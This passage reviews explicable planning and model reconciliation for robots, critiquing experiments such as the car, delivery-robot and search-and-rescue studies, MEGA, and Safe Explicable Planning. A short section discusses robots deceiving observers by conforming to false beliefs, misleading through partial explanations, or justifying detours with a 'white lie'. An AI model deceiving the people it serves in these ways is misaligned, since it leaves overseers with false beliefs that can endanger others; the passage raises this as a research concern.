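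Stern and colleagues use the same kind of stopping rule, but only for rewards that add up along a route. Their search can stop when the most optimistic estimate on the open list is no better than the best solution so far. The argument works for any score with a valid upper bound on every completion. However, the search must keep all the routes that might lead to a better plan, so the argument would not fix the printed version of reconciliation search.

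How much work the bound saves depends on the limit. When every action costs 1, m + r always equals L, and the bound simplifies to 1 − u/L, where u is the number of inexplicable actions so far. If the incumbent scores 0.8, the search can discard a partial plan after its second inexplicable action when the limit is 10, but only after its fourth when the limit is 20. A higher limit therefore gives the planner more plans to choose from but makes them harder to rule out.

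The bound assumes that later actions do not change earlier labels. This holds for Zhang and colleagues' rover, whose observer never revises a label. Kulkarni and colleagues had people judge each action in the context of the plan, and a later action can provide that context. For example, a detour to a cupboard may look pointless until the robot takes out a cup. With one of four actions explicable and six more to come, the formula gives a maximum of 7/10. If the later actions make the other three explicable, the plan can end with 10/10, but a search that relied on the bound might already have discarded it.

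The formula also does not apply to a random forest, which does not count explicable actions. Adding one action can move a distance across a threshold in many of the trees at once and abruptly raise or lower the predicted score.

A planner might still obtain a bound from the distances themselves. In the grid example, three of the robot's first four moves are not in the expected plan. Even if the robot later performed all four expected moves, the two plans would share only four of at least seven different moves, so the final action distance could not be below 1 − 4/7, or about 0.43. The planner could then look up the highest score the forest gives to any combination of distances the plan could still have. If the observer's model has several expected plans, the planner would have to repeat the calculation for each and use the highest result. Kulkarni and colleagues do not attempt this, and the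 bound might be too loose to save much work. It would also apply only to the predicted score, so people might prefer a different plan from the one the search proved best according to the forest.

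## The car and delivery-robot tests: what explicable plans cost

Kulkarni and colleagues tested reconciliation search on the simulated car and the delivery robot, the two settings for which they had trained an explicability score. In both, they compared the search's explicable plan with an optimal plan from standard Fast Downward, first on plan cost and then on how explicable people rated each plan. People's ratings are the more important check, because the search had already selected plans that the random forest scored highly.

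### Thirteen driving problems

The car test used 13 new problems. Kulkarni and colleagues set a high cost limit so that the search could reach the most explicable plans. Ten people then scored the plans the same way as in the training phase, and each plan's rating was the average of their scores.

The explicable plan got a higher rating than the optimal one on all 13 problems. It cost the same as the optimal plan on six of them and more on the other seven. Kulkarni and colleagues show the costs and ratings in charts, without averages, and report no statistical tests.

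The difference in ratings is probably not due to chance. If both plans in each pair were equally likely to get the higher rating, the explicable plan would get it in all 13 pairs with a probability of 1/2¹³, or about 0.0001. This calculation treats the problems as independent, although the raters all came from the same group of ten, so it is stronger evidence about similar driving problems than about other drivers. Kulkarni and colleagues also do not say whether everyone rated all 26 plans. If each person rated eight, as in training, each plan would have had only about three ratings.

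### Free explicability and paid explicability

A lane change shows why explicability can add to a plan's cost in one problem but not in another. Suppose that every action costs 1, and the goal is to be in the new lane with the indicator on. The plan costs 4 whether the car signals before or after its three sideways moves. Both plans are optimal, so a planner that only minimizes cost may return either. If the goal does not include the indicator, the car can change lanes without signaling at a cost of 3, so the explicable plan costs 1 more than the optimal one.

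When plans tie on cost, the designer does not have to decide how to weigh explicability against cost. The planner can find the lowest possible cost and then choose the most explicable plan at that cost. In the weighted sum, any α above 0 ranks tied plans in the same order. The six tied problems are encouraging because the search could have returned a much costlier plan, but the explicable plan it found was still optimal.

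For the other seven problems, Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the extra cost to making the car's behaviour explicable, but explicability may require less extra cost than they report. They compared the explicable plan with a single optimal plan, which Fast Downward had chosen without regard to explicability, and another optimal plan might have looked more sensible. The high cost limit could also have inflated the extra cost, because the search ignores differences in cost below the limit. The following invented example shows both effects.

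| Plan | Cost | Explicability score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan from an ordinary planner | 10 | 0.60 |
| Another optimal plan | 10 | 0.75 |
| Slightly longer plan | 11 | 0.88 |
| Most explicable plan | 16 | 0.90 |

Comparing only the first and last plans, as in the car test, would show that explicability rose by 0.30 and plan cost by 6. But half of that gain in explicability added no cost, and another 0.13 added only 1. The remaining 0.02 added 5, a trade few designers would want.

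The researchers could have found these intermediate plans by repeating the search with different cost limits, starting at the optimal cost and rising in steps of, say, 10%. The best score at each limit would show how explicable a plan can be within that limit. Sreedharan and colleagues describe explicable planning as a problem with two objectives, which they combine into one sum to keep the formulation simple. Results for several limits would let a designer see the trade-off before choosing a weight or a cost limit.

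Some of the car's extra cost may also come from how the researchers wrote the robot's model. In that model, a car at a four-way stop goes through three waiting steps before it moves off, but most drivers in the questionnaire expected it to go when its turn came. To allow this, Kulkarni and colleagues gave the model a second version of each action for leaving the stop, and one of the two versions had a higher cost. They don't say which, but it was probably the new one, since the car would otherwise have had little reason to wait. The explicable plan could then have a higher cost in the model but take less time on a real road.

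### Separate trips for drinks and electronics

The second test used a Fetch robot, which has one arm and carries items on a tray between a kitchen, a reception and an employee's desk. Nine people rated plans for eight new problems by looking at pictures of each plan's stages. They gave the explicable plans higher scores, and gave the lowest scores to plans in which the robot saved effort by stacking cups on electronic devices.

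Every explicable plan cost more than the optimal one because the robot carried drinks and devices separately. Suppose loading an item, unloading it and driving between two rooms cost 1 each, and a cup and a device both have to go from the kitchen to a desk. Taking them together requires two loads, one drive and two unloads, at a cost of 5. The explicable plan takes them separately, which adds a drive back to the kitchen and a second drive to the desk. This raises the cost by 40%, to 7, and reordering the actions cannot avoid the extra driving.

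The result does not show how often explicability requires a suboptimal plan in ordinary deliveries. All eight problems resembled the researchers' main example, in which a drink and a device go to the same place. A robot that carried only parcels would not face this conflict. The short version that Kulkarni and colleagues published in 2019 includes only the delivery test, so it omits the six driving problems where the explicable plans were also optimal.

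The delivery ratings are also harder to interpret than those for the tied driving problems, because extra actions alone can raise a plan's score. In the example, two odd actions out of five give a score of 0.60, but two out of seven give 0.71. Separate trips probably removed the actions people disliked, but some of the improvement could come from the added driving. This is less of a concern for the tied problems, where the two plans had equal cost and so probably similar numbers of actions. Asking people to rate the whole plan, as Zhang and colleagues did in the block-tower study, would have helped to separate the two effects.

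### A mistaken observer or a missing cost?

In the delivery test, the expert who wrote the observer's model gave a higher cost to risky actions, such as carrying a cup and a device on the same tray, because the items might get damaged. In its optimal plans, the robot still carried them together. Kulkarni and colleagues describe spills onto the electronics as a real risk. If so, the observer is right to worry, and the robot's model leaves out a cost it should include.

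Let p be the chance of a spill on a joint trip and D the cost of the damage, in the same units as the robot's actions. The expected cost of the joint trip in the example is then

5 + p · D,

while two separate trips still cost 7. Separate trips are therefore better whenever p · D is greater than 2. If a ruined device costs 200, a spill risk above 1% is enough. With this risk in its model, an ordinary planner would choose the separate trips on grounds of cost alone, and the extra driving would be the price of protecting the device.

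If the cup has a tight lid, p may be close to 0. An observer who does not know about the lid would still expect separate trips, but this time the observer would be wrong, and the robot would add 2 to its plan cost only to match that expectation. The robot's actions, the observer's expectations and probably the ratings would be the same in both cases, so a designer cannot tell from the ratings alone whether to correct the robot's model or make the robot conform to a false belief.

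The car test also mixes objections from mistaken observers with objections to behavior that is actually bad. A passenger who dislikes a precise but sharp lane change may be underestimating the car's steering, but a driver who dislikes a late signal is objecting to bad driving that the robot's model allowed. The observers in the block-tower study were more clearly mistaken, because they could not tell that the heavy blocks were heavy.

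If the robot's model omits a real danger, the cost figures make the optimal plan look better than it is and the explicable plan look too costly. Kulkarni and colleagues could have checked this in the delivery test by adding the spill risk to the robot's model and running the ordinary planner again. If the planner then chose separate trips on a problem, that problem would no longer count as one where the robot had to give up optimality to be explicable.

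### Eight solutions, but no clock

Reconciliation search is an anytime algorithm, so a test should also show how quickly its plans improve. Kulkarni and colleagues plot the explicability scores of the first eight plans it found for each driving problem, and conclude that the search finds plans with "incrementally better explicability scores". The scores are the forest's predictions, since people rated only the plans in the final comparison.

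The graph's horizontal axis shows the solution number, whereas tests of anytime algorithms normally plot elapsed time. Two searches can look identical on such a graph but take very different amounts of time, as in this invented example.

| Solution | Score | Found by the first search after | Found by the second search after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 second | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2 seconds | 6 minutes |
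| 3 | 0.85 | 3 seconds | 2 hours |

The first search might suit a delivery robot that has to leave soon. The second would be useful only for a task planned well in advance. Kulkarni and colleagues report no running times, so it is unclear which of the two reconciliation search resembles.

Counting solutions can also make a poorly guided search look good. A search whose first plan scored 0.85 would have a flat line on the graph because it had little left to improve. A search that started at 0.60 and reached 0.85 on its eighth attempt would have a rising line, even though it took longer to find a plan of the same quality.

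Even a search with no guidance would show some improvement in its incumbent. If eight plans with different scores arrive in random order, the chance that the kth plan is the best so far is 1/k. After the first plan, the expected number of improvements is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8 ≈ 1.7.

If every plan scored higher than the one before, chance would be a poor explanation, because only one of the 40,320 possible orders runs from the lowest score to the highest. But this would not show that the search was fast.

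Planning researchers usually measure how much work a search does as well as its result, as Hansen and Zhou did for anytime A*. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) compared how many of 1,831 problems each planner solved, how many states it expanded and how long it took, with a limit of 1,800 seconds on a single processor core. For reconciliation search, the most useful graph would plot the incumbent's score against time and mark when the first plan was found. Counts of expanded states would help too, because they do not depend on the speed of the computer.

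### No direct comparison with other explicable planners

Both tests compare reconciliation search with a planner that ignores explicability. They show that taking the observer into account can improve people's ratings, but not that this search is a good way to do it. Zhang and colleagues' FF-EXPD was already available and used the same kind of score, so the two could have been compared on the same problems. Because FF-EXPD stops at its first plan, the comparison would have helped test whether continuing the search was worth the time.

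Later planners define explicability in other ways. In *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), a plan's score is the probability that it belongs to a set of candidate plans from the observer's model. Comparing such methods by their own scores would be misleading, because each planner would have an advantage on the measure it was designed to maximise. A fair comparison would require people to rate plans from all the methods, preferably with each planner given the same planning time and cost limit.

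No later replication or benchmark of reconciliation search has been found. Sreedharan and colleagues present the algorithm again in their book, but their account of it includes no new tests. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) compares two algorithms on standard planning problems, but for a different task: they search for an explanation of a plan and leave the plan unchanged.

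A small experiment could show whether the learned score helps during the search or only at the end. One planner would generate plans in order of cost and use the forest to pick the best of those it finished. The other would use the forest to guide every step, as reconciliation search does. If both had the same forest, cost limit and running time, any difference between their plans would come from the guidance. On the six driving problems where an optimal plan was also explicable, the simpler planner might well have found it first.

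## Explaining a plan instead of changing it: the search-and-rescue studies

The delivery robot can avoid worrying people about spills by making two trips. If the cup has a tight lid, the robot can instead make one trip and mention the lid. Mentioning the lid is an example of model reconciliation, which means telling the observer facts about the robot's model so that its plan makes sense. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) introduced the idea.

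The robot keeps its optimal plan π and looks for an explanation E, a set of corrections to the observer's model. A correction may concern the starting state, the goal, or the conditions and effects of an action. Write M for the observer's model and M + E for the same model after the corrections. The explanation is complete if

cost of π in M + E = lowest cost of any plan in M + E.

An observer who accepts the corrections and works out the best plan will agree with the robot. Listing every difference between the two models always achieves this, but it can overwhelm the observer with irrelevant facts. Researchers therefore look for a minimally complete explanation, the shortest one that makes the plan optimal in the corrected model.

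In the darkened room, mentioning the faulty wheels would not be enough, because the observer would then expect the robot to use the switch, at a cost of 6, and would still put the cost of breaking the bulb at 20. The robot would also have to say that it assigns a cost of only 2 to breaking the bulb, and the owner would probably ask for a change to the robot's model. Explaining a plan can therefore expose a missing cost that would stay hidden if the robot just used the switch.

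### MEGA: choosing the plan and the explanation together

In a rescue, the commander may be too busy for a long explanation, or the radio link may be too slow. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, present an algorithm called MEGA that can accept a somewhat costlier plan if it is easier to explain. MEGA minimises

|E| + α · [cost(π) − cost(π*)],

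where |E| is the number of corrections, π* is an optimal plan, and both costs come from the robot's model. The robot must be able to carry out π, and π must be optimal in the corrected observer's model. In the weighted-sum objective, a large α favours the expected plan. Here α multiplies the extra plan cost, so a large α favours the robot's own optimal plan.

MEGA searches through versions of the observer's model:

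1. It starts with the observer's model as it is and an empty explanation.
2. It takes the version with the fewest corrections off the open list, finds the optimal plans in it, and picks the one that costs the robot least.
3. It computes the objective for this plan and keeps the plan if the value is the lowest so far.
4. If the plan is also optimal in the robot's model, the search stops and returns the best plan it has kept, with its explanation.
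5. Otherwise, it creates new versions with one more correction each, either removing a mistaken belief or adding a missing fact, and returns to step 2.

The search can stop at step 4 because no remaining version can give a lower objective. The plan found there has no extra cost, so its objective equals its number of corrections. Every remaining version needs at least as many corrections, and extra cost cannot be negative.

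In this invented example, a robot has to photograph a room it can reach by the main corridor, a side corridor or a shortcut through two collapsed walls. Debris in the main corridor slows the robot down. The commander has the old map, which shows neither the debris nor the openings in the walls.

| Route | Cost in the robot's model | Cost in the commander's model |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 16 | 5 |
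| Side corridor | 9 | 9 |
| Shortcut | 6 | Impossible |

If the robot explains nothing, it has to take the main corridor. If it mentions only the debris, the commander expects it to take the side corridor. To justify the shortcut, it has to mention the debris as well as both openings, because a commander who still thought the main corridor was clear would prefer that route to the shortcut.

| Outcome | Corrections | Extra plan cost | Objective |
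|---|---|---|---|
| Conform: main corridor | 0 | 10 | 10α |
| Compromise: side corridor | 1 | 3 | 1 + 3α |
| Explain fully: shortcut | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The robot conforms if α is below 1/7, compromises if it is between 1/7 and 2/3, and explains fully if it is above 2/3. Chakraborti and colleagues call such a compromise a balanced plan.

When α = 0, MEGA ignores plan cost and chooses the plan that needs the shortest explanation, though even that plan might need some explanation. In a demonstration with a Fetch robot, rubble completely blocked the route the commander expected. The robot could clear rubble from another passage and explain one change to the map, or take its optimal route and explain three.

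At the other extreme, Chakraborti and colleagues show that setting α to the total number of differences between the models gives an optimal plan with the shortest possible explanation, provided every suboptimal plan costs at least 1 more than the optimum. On the invented map, α would be 3. If the designer measured the same costs in units ten times as large, the side corridor would cost only 0.3 extra and score 1 + 3 · 0.3 = 1.9, so the robot would still compromise.

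A single search works for every value of α, because the planner can store each version's number of corrections and extra cost, then rescore the versions later. If α is fixed, the search could often stop sooner. With α = 0.1, for example, conforming scores 1 on the invented map, and every other version needs at least one correction, so none can score lower. The same reasoning would turn MEGA into an anytime algorithm with an error bound, which reconciliation search lacks. The bound would be the best objective value so far minus the smallest number of corrections on the open list.

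Each version of the observer's model is a separate planning problem, and ten differences allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore tested a faster variant that examines only the first optimal plan it finds in each version. It can miss a good compromise if the robot cannot carry out that plan. Even with this variant, a bartending problem took 19 seconds with two differences and 5,576 seconds (over an hour and a half) with ten. Times for six problems with ten differences ranged from 53 to 5,576 seconds.

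### People as explainers and as commanders

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations in a mock rescue, reported in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an empirical follow-up to the 2017 paper with the same main title. They first had people play the robot and justify routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Twelve people could say as much as they liked, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Ten others had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. People were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some also compared the cost of other routes.

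In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with a robot's route and had to decide whether the route was optimal or just workable. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or skip the map. On six maps, the robot proposed its optimal plan. On the other six, it could also propose a balanced plan with a short explanation, or an explicable plan that was optimal on the participant's map, with an empty explanation.

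Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. The researchers also warned of a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route, although none of the routes were impossible. Participants received $10 plus a bonus of up to $10.

Chakraborti and colleagues used the results to examine the trade-off in MEGA. They report 382 responses, though 27 people with 12 maps each would give only 324. They compared requests for explanations using 54 responses from two maps that had all three kinds of plan. Of these, 13 were to explicable plans and 12 to balanced ones, which leaves 29 for the robot's optimal plans.

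People asked for an explanation almost a third of the time when the plan was explicable. They asked about 75–80% of the time for balanced plans and the robot's optimal plans, both of which looked suboptimal on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, as they had predicted. But 12 responses are too few to establish that the rates are equal. If 9 of 12 people ask, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 91%.

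If the rates are similar, compromising shortens the explanation but doesn't make people less likely to need one. A shorter explanation helps when each correction takes effort to send or understand, but much less when the main problem is interrupting the commander at all.

The scoring also encouraged people to ask for explanations. Someone who is right with probability p without an explanation can expect 50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20 points. If an explanation guarantees the right answer, asking for one yields 45 points, so asking is better unless p is above 65/70, or about 93%. A person who asked about all 12 maps and answered correctly each time would score 540, exactly enough for the top bonus. Requests for explanations of explicable plans may therefore reflect caution more than surprise, as Chakraborti and colleagues also suspected.

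After receiving an explanation, most people judged the plan correctly, even when the explanation showed only that the route was possible, not that it was the best. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The experiment did not ask whether they would let the robot go ahead, so it is better evidence of how well people understood the plans than of whether they would accept them.

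The table gives the average explanation length and plan cost.

| Plan | Corrections | Cost in the robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | None | 16 |

The average plan cost is about 55% higher for balanced plans than for optimal ones, and nearly three times as high for explicable plans as for optimal ones. Going from an optimal to a balanced plan removes 1.5 corrections and adds 3 units of plan cost, or 2 units per correction. Removing the last correction adds another 7.5 units. These differences are only approximate because the averages come from different sets of cases (124 optimal, 25 balanced and 40 explicable). Still, they suggest that explaining one well-chosen fact can save the robot a lot of work.

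People varied in how often they asked. Chakraborti and colleagues saw signs of two groups, one much more cautious than the other, and suggested learning α for each person.

### Explanations as actions in the plan

MEGA searches over models and solves a new planning problem for each one. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) instead puts the explanations and the robot's actions into one planning problem. Its states record what is true and, separately, what the observer believes. The robot can drive along a passage only if the passage is clear and the commander believes it is. An explanatory action, such as "explain that the passage from P2 to P3 is clear", changes the belief and has its own cost. An ordinary planner can then decide what to explain, if anything, and which route to take.

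In one search-and-rescue example, a robot must go from P1 to P17. The commander wrongly believes that fire blocks the passage from P2 to P3 and that the passage from P16 to P17 is clear. Driving along a passage adds 10 to the plan's cost. If each explanation adds 1, the robot corrects both beliefs and drives its optimal route of eight passages, for a total of 82. If each explanation adds 100, that plan would total 280, so the robot goes through a door instead and explains only that the passage from P16 to P17 is blocked. The commander had thought the door was locked, but seeing it open corrects that belief without an explanation.

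The combined problem guarantees only that the commander considers the plan possible. If the robot explained only that the passage from P2 to P3 was clear, the commander would accept the route but wonder why the robot had not gone through P16, which still seems to have a lower cost. So whenever the planner reaches the goal, it must also check that the plan is optimal in the commander's corrected model. When Sreedharan and colleagues replaced the optimality requirement with a penalty, the robot took the route through the door without explaining anything. MEGA allows no inexplicability to remain, but in their later book they generalise the penalty approach to an objective with three weighted terms: plan cost, communication cost and a penalty for any remaining inexplicability.

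Finding a plan that both sides consider possible is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, so tracking beliefs does not make the problem fundamentally harder. Sreedharan and colleagues compared their method with the fast variant of MEGA on 15 problems in each of five standard settings. In most settings, the models differed by ten random changes.

| Setting | Solved, new method | Solved, model search | Average seconds, new method | Average seconds, model search |
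|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 13 | 569 | 2,319 |
| Elevator | 15 | 1 | 59 | 3,382 |
| Gripper | 5 | 6 | 2,302 | 2,094 |
| Driverlog | 4 | 2 | 2,740 | 3,159 |
| Satellite | 2 | 0 | 3,187 | 3,600 |

The new method solved 39 of the 75 problems, and the model search solved 22. Most of the gap comes from the elevator problems; without them, the totals are 24 and 21. The averages include unsolved problems, counted at the time limit. Sreedharan and colleagues give that limit as 30 minutes, but a method that solved nothing averaged 3,600 seconds, which implies an hour. Neither method is fast enough for a robot that has to leave soon, at least with this many differences. However, the new method guarantees an optimal combination of plan and explanation, which the fast variant of MEGA does not.

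### Explaining without a written observer's model

All of these planners need the observer's model in advance. Recent work with language models relaxes this requirement by waiting for the person to ask. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. If the user asks why the arm can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model checks whether the robot's model includes such an object, whether the robot currently detects one, and whether some condition blocks the action, and the system gives the first mismatch as the explanation.

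The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can object that the drawer is closed, and the system changes the robot's model. MEGA assumes that the robot's model is correct wherever the models differ. That assumption would be wrong for a delivery robot whose model omits the risk of a spill.

On 40 test cases, each run three times, the system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of failures caused by an unmet condition. Many errors came from odd names in the robot's database, such as a cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a small dictionary raised the accuracy on unmet conditions from 79% to 92%. Besch and colleagues used a small open-weight model from 2025, so a current one might do better. They have not yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

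The system explains why an action is impossible, whereas MEGA explains why a whole plan is the best one. Besch and colleagues leave explanations of optimality to future work. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (April 2026) notes the opposite gap in the older research, describing model reconciliation and explicable planning as limited to optimal solutions of classical planning problems.

### False beliefs that conforming leaves in place

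Kulkarni and colleagues argue that explanations add to people's mental load, especially during a critical mission or when there are several corrections to absorb. Sometimes the robot cannot communicate, and it can then avoid confusing people only by following the plan they expect. The number of corrections may understate the effort an explanation requires, because the person also has to work out which plan is best on the corrected map.

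Conforming, however, leaves the person's mistake uncorrected. On the invented map, a commander who watches the robot take the main corridor will keep believing it is clear, and may send a medical team that way. Kulkarni and colleagues recognise that this could be abused, and their ideas for future work include a robot "being deceptive by conforming to or reinforcing wrong human expectations".

A balanced plan can mislead too. The robot truthfully mentions the debris but not the shortcut it also knows about, so the commander wrongly concludes that the side corridor is the best route. The commander learns the best route only from the full explanation.

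Explanations can also be false. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* points out that a planner free to make false statements could deceive people. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) gives a rescue example in which several patches of rubble force a detour. The robot could instead justify the detour with one short white lie, that a door is blocked. MEGA rules out such lies because it only moves the observer's model closer to the robot's.

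The best choice also depends on how often the robot repeats the task. Conforming makes every trip less efficient, but the robot may need to explain only once. With α = 0.1 on the invented map, conforming scores n over n trips, compromising scores 1 + 0.3n, and explaining fully scores 3, where lower is better. The robot should therefore conform for a single trip, compromise for two to six, and explain fully for seven or more, provided that the commander remembers the corrections and the building does not change again. MEGA considers one plan at a time, so it would conform on every trip.

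A designer could also require the robot to correct any false belief that might endanger someone, even if the robot's own plan does not depend on that belief. On the invented map, the robot would then always report the debris. It could no longer justify taking the main corridor, and α would only determine whether it takes the side corridor or the shortcut.

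## Limiting the performance given up: Safe Explicable Planning and its relatives

MEGA and the original objective of explicable planning both use a weight to control how much performance the robot gives up, but some compromises cannot be reached with any weight. Later methods therefore limit the performance loss and search for the most explicable behaviour within that limit.

### Compromises that no weight selects

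Suppose a robot has three possible plans. The last three columns give the weighted sum, cost + α · distance, for three values of α.

| Plan | Cost | Distance from the expected plan | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10 | 1.0 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Compromise | 14 | 0.7 | 17.5 | 21 | 24.5 |
| Expected | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The compromise never has the lowest sum, because it beats the optimal plan only if α is above 4/0.3 (about 13.3) and beats the expected plan only if α is below 6/0.7 (about 8.6). But if the designer limits the cost to 15, the expected plan is no longer allowed, and the compromise is the most explicable plan left.

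The weighted sum does not select the compromise because a mixture of the other two plans does better. A robot that followed the expected plan on 30% of its trips and the optimal plan on the rest would average a distance of 0.7 and a cost of 13, compared with a cost of 14 for the compromise. But a robot whose battery runs out at 15 cannot use this mixture, because it could not complete the expected plan. In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that a weighted sum finds only the trade-offs that no mixture of other trade-offs beats.

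Using α as a ceiling on the extra cost does not solve the problem. If a designer who can accept 5 extra units sets α to 5, the planner returns the optimal plan and explicability does not improve.

Kalavadia and colleagues prefer to minimise the larger of the two weighted terms instead of their sum. With max(cost, 20 · distance), the optimal plan scores 20, the compromise 14 and the expected plan 20, so the planner chooses the compromise. With suitable weights, this method can select any plan in the Pareto set. However, minimising the weighted maximum is NP-hard, whereas a planner can minimise a weighted sum efficiently when costs add up along a path. Their algorithm repeatedly removes a section of a path and replans that section with a weighted sum. It was 10 to 100 times faster than earlier methods but does not guarantee the best path.

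A limit also has a weakness, as reconciliation search showed, because a planner that ignores cost below the limit may give up as much performance as the limit allows in return for a tiny gain.

### Explicable Policy Search: matching what people expect under uncertainty

The planners so far assume that every action has one certain outcome. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) drops this assumption but keeps the weighted sum. It models the task as a Markov decision process, in which an action earns a reward and can lead to different next states, each with its own probability. The robot therefore needs a policy instead of a fixed plan. A policy's return is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less, so a higher return is better.

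Their example is a drone in a strong wind that the observer does not know about. The observer expects it to fly almost straight, which the wind makes impossible. A smooth curve has a higher return because it needs fewer sharp turns, but a zigzag stays closer to the expected line.

With uncertain outcomes, the same policy can produce many different trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Gong and Zhang therefore compare two probability distributions: p_R(τ), the probability that the robot produces trajectory τ, and p_H(τ), the probability that the observer gives it. The policy should maximise

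return in the robot's model − λ · D(p_R ‖ p_H),

where λ is a weight and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p_R ‖ p_H) = Σ p_R(τ) · log[p_R(τ) / p_H(τ)], summed over all trajectories.

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the explicability score is its negative. Suppose an observer expects a robot to go left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. The divergence is log(1/0.7), or about 0.36, for a robot that always goes left, and log(1/0.3), or about 1.20, for one that always goes right. The most explicable robot goes left 70% of the time. Gong and Zhang chose this measure on the grounds that behaviour can also surprise people by occurring more often than they expect.

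The robot does not know p_H. Learning it directly would mean learning both how the observer thinks the world works and what the observer thinks the robot will do, which Gong and Zhang consider impractical. They show that the sum of two logarithms is enough:

u(s, a) = log(probability the observer gives to the next state) + log(probability the observer gives to the action).

They call u a surrogate reward and learn it from pairwise choices. People see two short pieces of robot behaviour and pick the more expected one. If U₁ and U₂ are the totals of u over the two pieces, the model assumes that people pick the first with probability

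exp(U₁) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂)].

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give about 73%. Training adjusts u until the choices people made become likely. The robot then learns a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with u added to its own reward.

Expanding the divergence also produces two terms that reward randomness, one for the robot's policy and one for its surroundings. The second term draws the robot towards places where outcomes are less certain. Gong and Zhang explain that the robot's choice of action matters less there, so departures from the expected policy are less visible. A designer might still not want to reward a car for choosing a road where it is harder to control.

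The first tests of the method used four simulated navigation tasks, with a program standing in for the observer. In tasks 1 and 2, the observer wrongly believed that the robot was more likely to fall into a pit when it was near one. In tasks 3 and 4, the observer expected the robot to slip on ice and cope well with sand. In fact, the robot handled ice well, but it easily got stuck on sand in task 3 and incurred a higher penalty for crossing it in task 4. The table compares the new method with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm that used only the robot's reward. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

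| Task | Return, new method | Return, reward only | Explicability, new method | Explicability, reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| 2 | 94.1 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 91.0 |
| 3 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 91.9 |
| 4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 90.8 |

The new method gave up at most two points of return and gained one to three points of explicability. In task 3 it had a higher return than the reward-only policy, which therefore cannot have been optimal. The explicability figures are hard to interpret because they include positive values, which a negative divergence cannot have. They must be on some other scale, and they are most useful for ranking the methods.

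The robot went around the pit in tasks 1 and 2, crossed the ice in task 3 against the observer's expectation, and took the expected sandy route in task 4. Two other methods did worse in task 3. One learned only from the observer's choices and averaged a return of −51. The other multiplied two separately learned policies together and averaged −179 because the policies cancelled out where they disagreed.

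Gong and Zhang then simulated a car on a sleety motorway behind another car that suddenly slowed down. Twelve of the 14 people whose choices trained the method believed the brakes would work well on the sleet. Eleven new participants rated one demonstration of each method out of 10. The reward-only car swerved at once and averaged 5.0. The car trained only on people's choices braked, came dangerously close to the car in front, and averaged 5.9. The new method's car braked first, then changed lanes, and averaged 7.6.

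The three averages differed significantly (p = 0.037), but the test treated all 33 ratings as independent even though each person gave three. Gong and Zhang report no tests between pairs of methods. The result also depended on λ, which they had to tune by hand in the navigation tasks. With a larger λ, the car might have kept braking for as long as the mistaken participants expected.

### Safe Explicable Planning: a floor under the robot's return

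*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) replaced the weight with a minimum level of performance. For example, a robot has to hand over a box and can put it at A, close to the person, or at B, farther away. A cup near A may be empty, in which case knocking it over does no harm, or full, in which case a spill could cause an electric shock. The person cannot see whether the cup is full and expects the robot to use A.

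Write V_R^π(s) for the return of policy π from state s in the robot's model, V_R*(s) for the highest possible return from s in that model, and V_H^π(s) for the return of π in the observer's model. The problem is to

maximise V_H^π(s), subject to V_R^π(s) ≥ δ · V_R*(s) in every state s.

The designer chooses δ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. Explicability here is the return in the observer's model. This assumes a rational observer, who expects a policy more strongly the higher its return in that model.

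Suppose, using invented numbers, that a delivery is worth 10 at either place in the robot's model, but 10 at A and only 6 at B in the observer's model. With an empty cup, the robot chooses A. With a full cup, A carries a 5% chance of damage, with a penalty of 100, so its expected return falls to 10 − 5 = 5. If δ is 0.9, the expected return must be at least 9, and the robot chooses B. If δ is 0.5, the minimum is 5, so the robot chooses A despite the 5% chance of a dangerous spill. Because the floor applies to the expected return, it rules out a plan with a small chance of disaster only if the penalty and δ are high enough.

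The performance floor applies in every state because the robot might start from any of them. It therefore also holds at every later step, and good performance in common situations cannot make up for terrible behaviour in a rare one.

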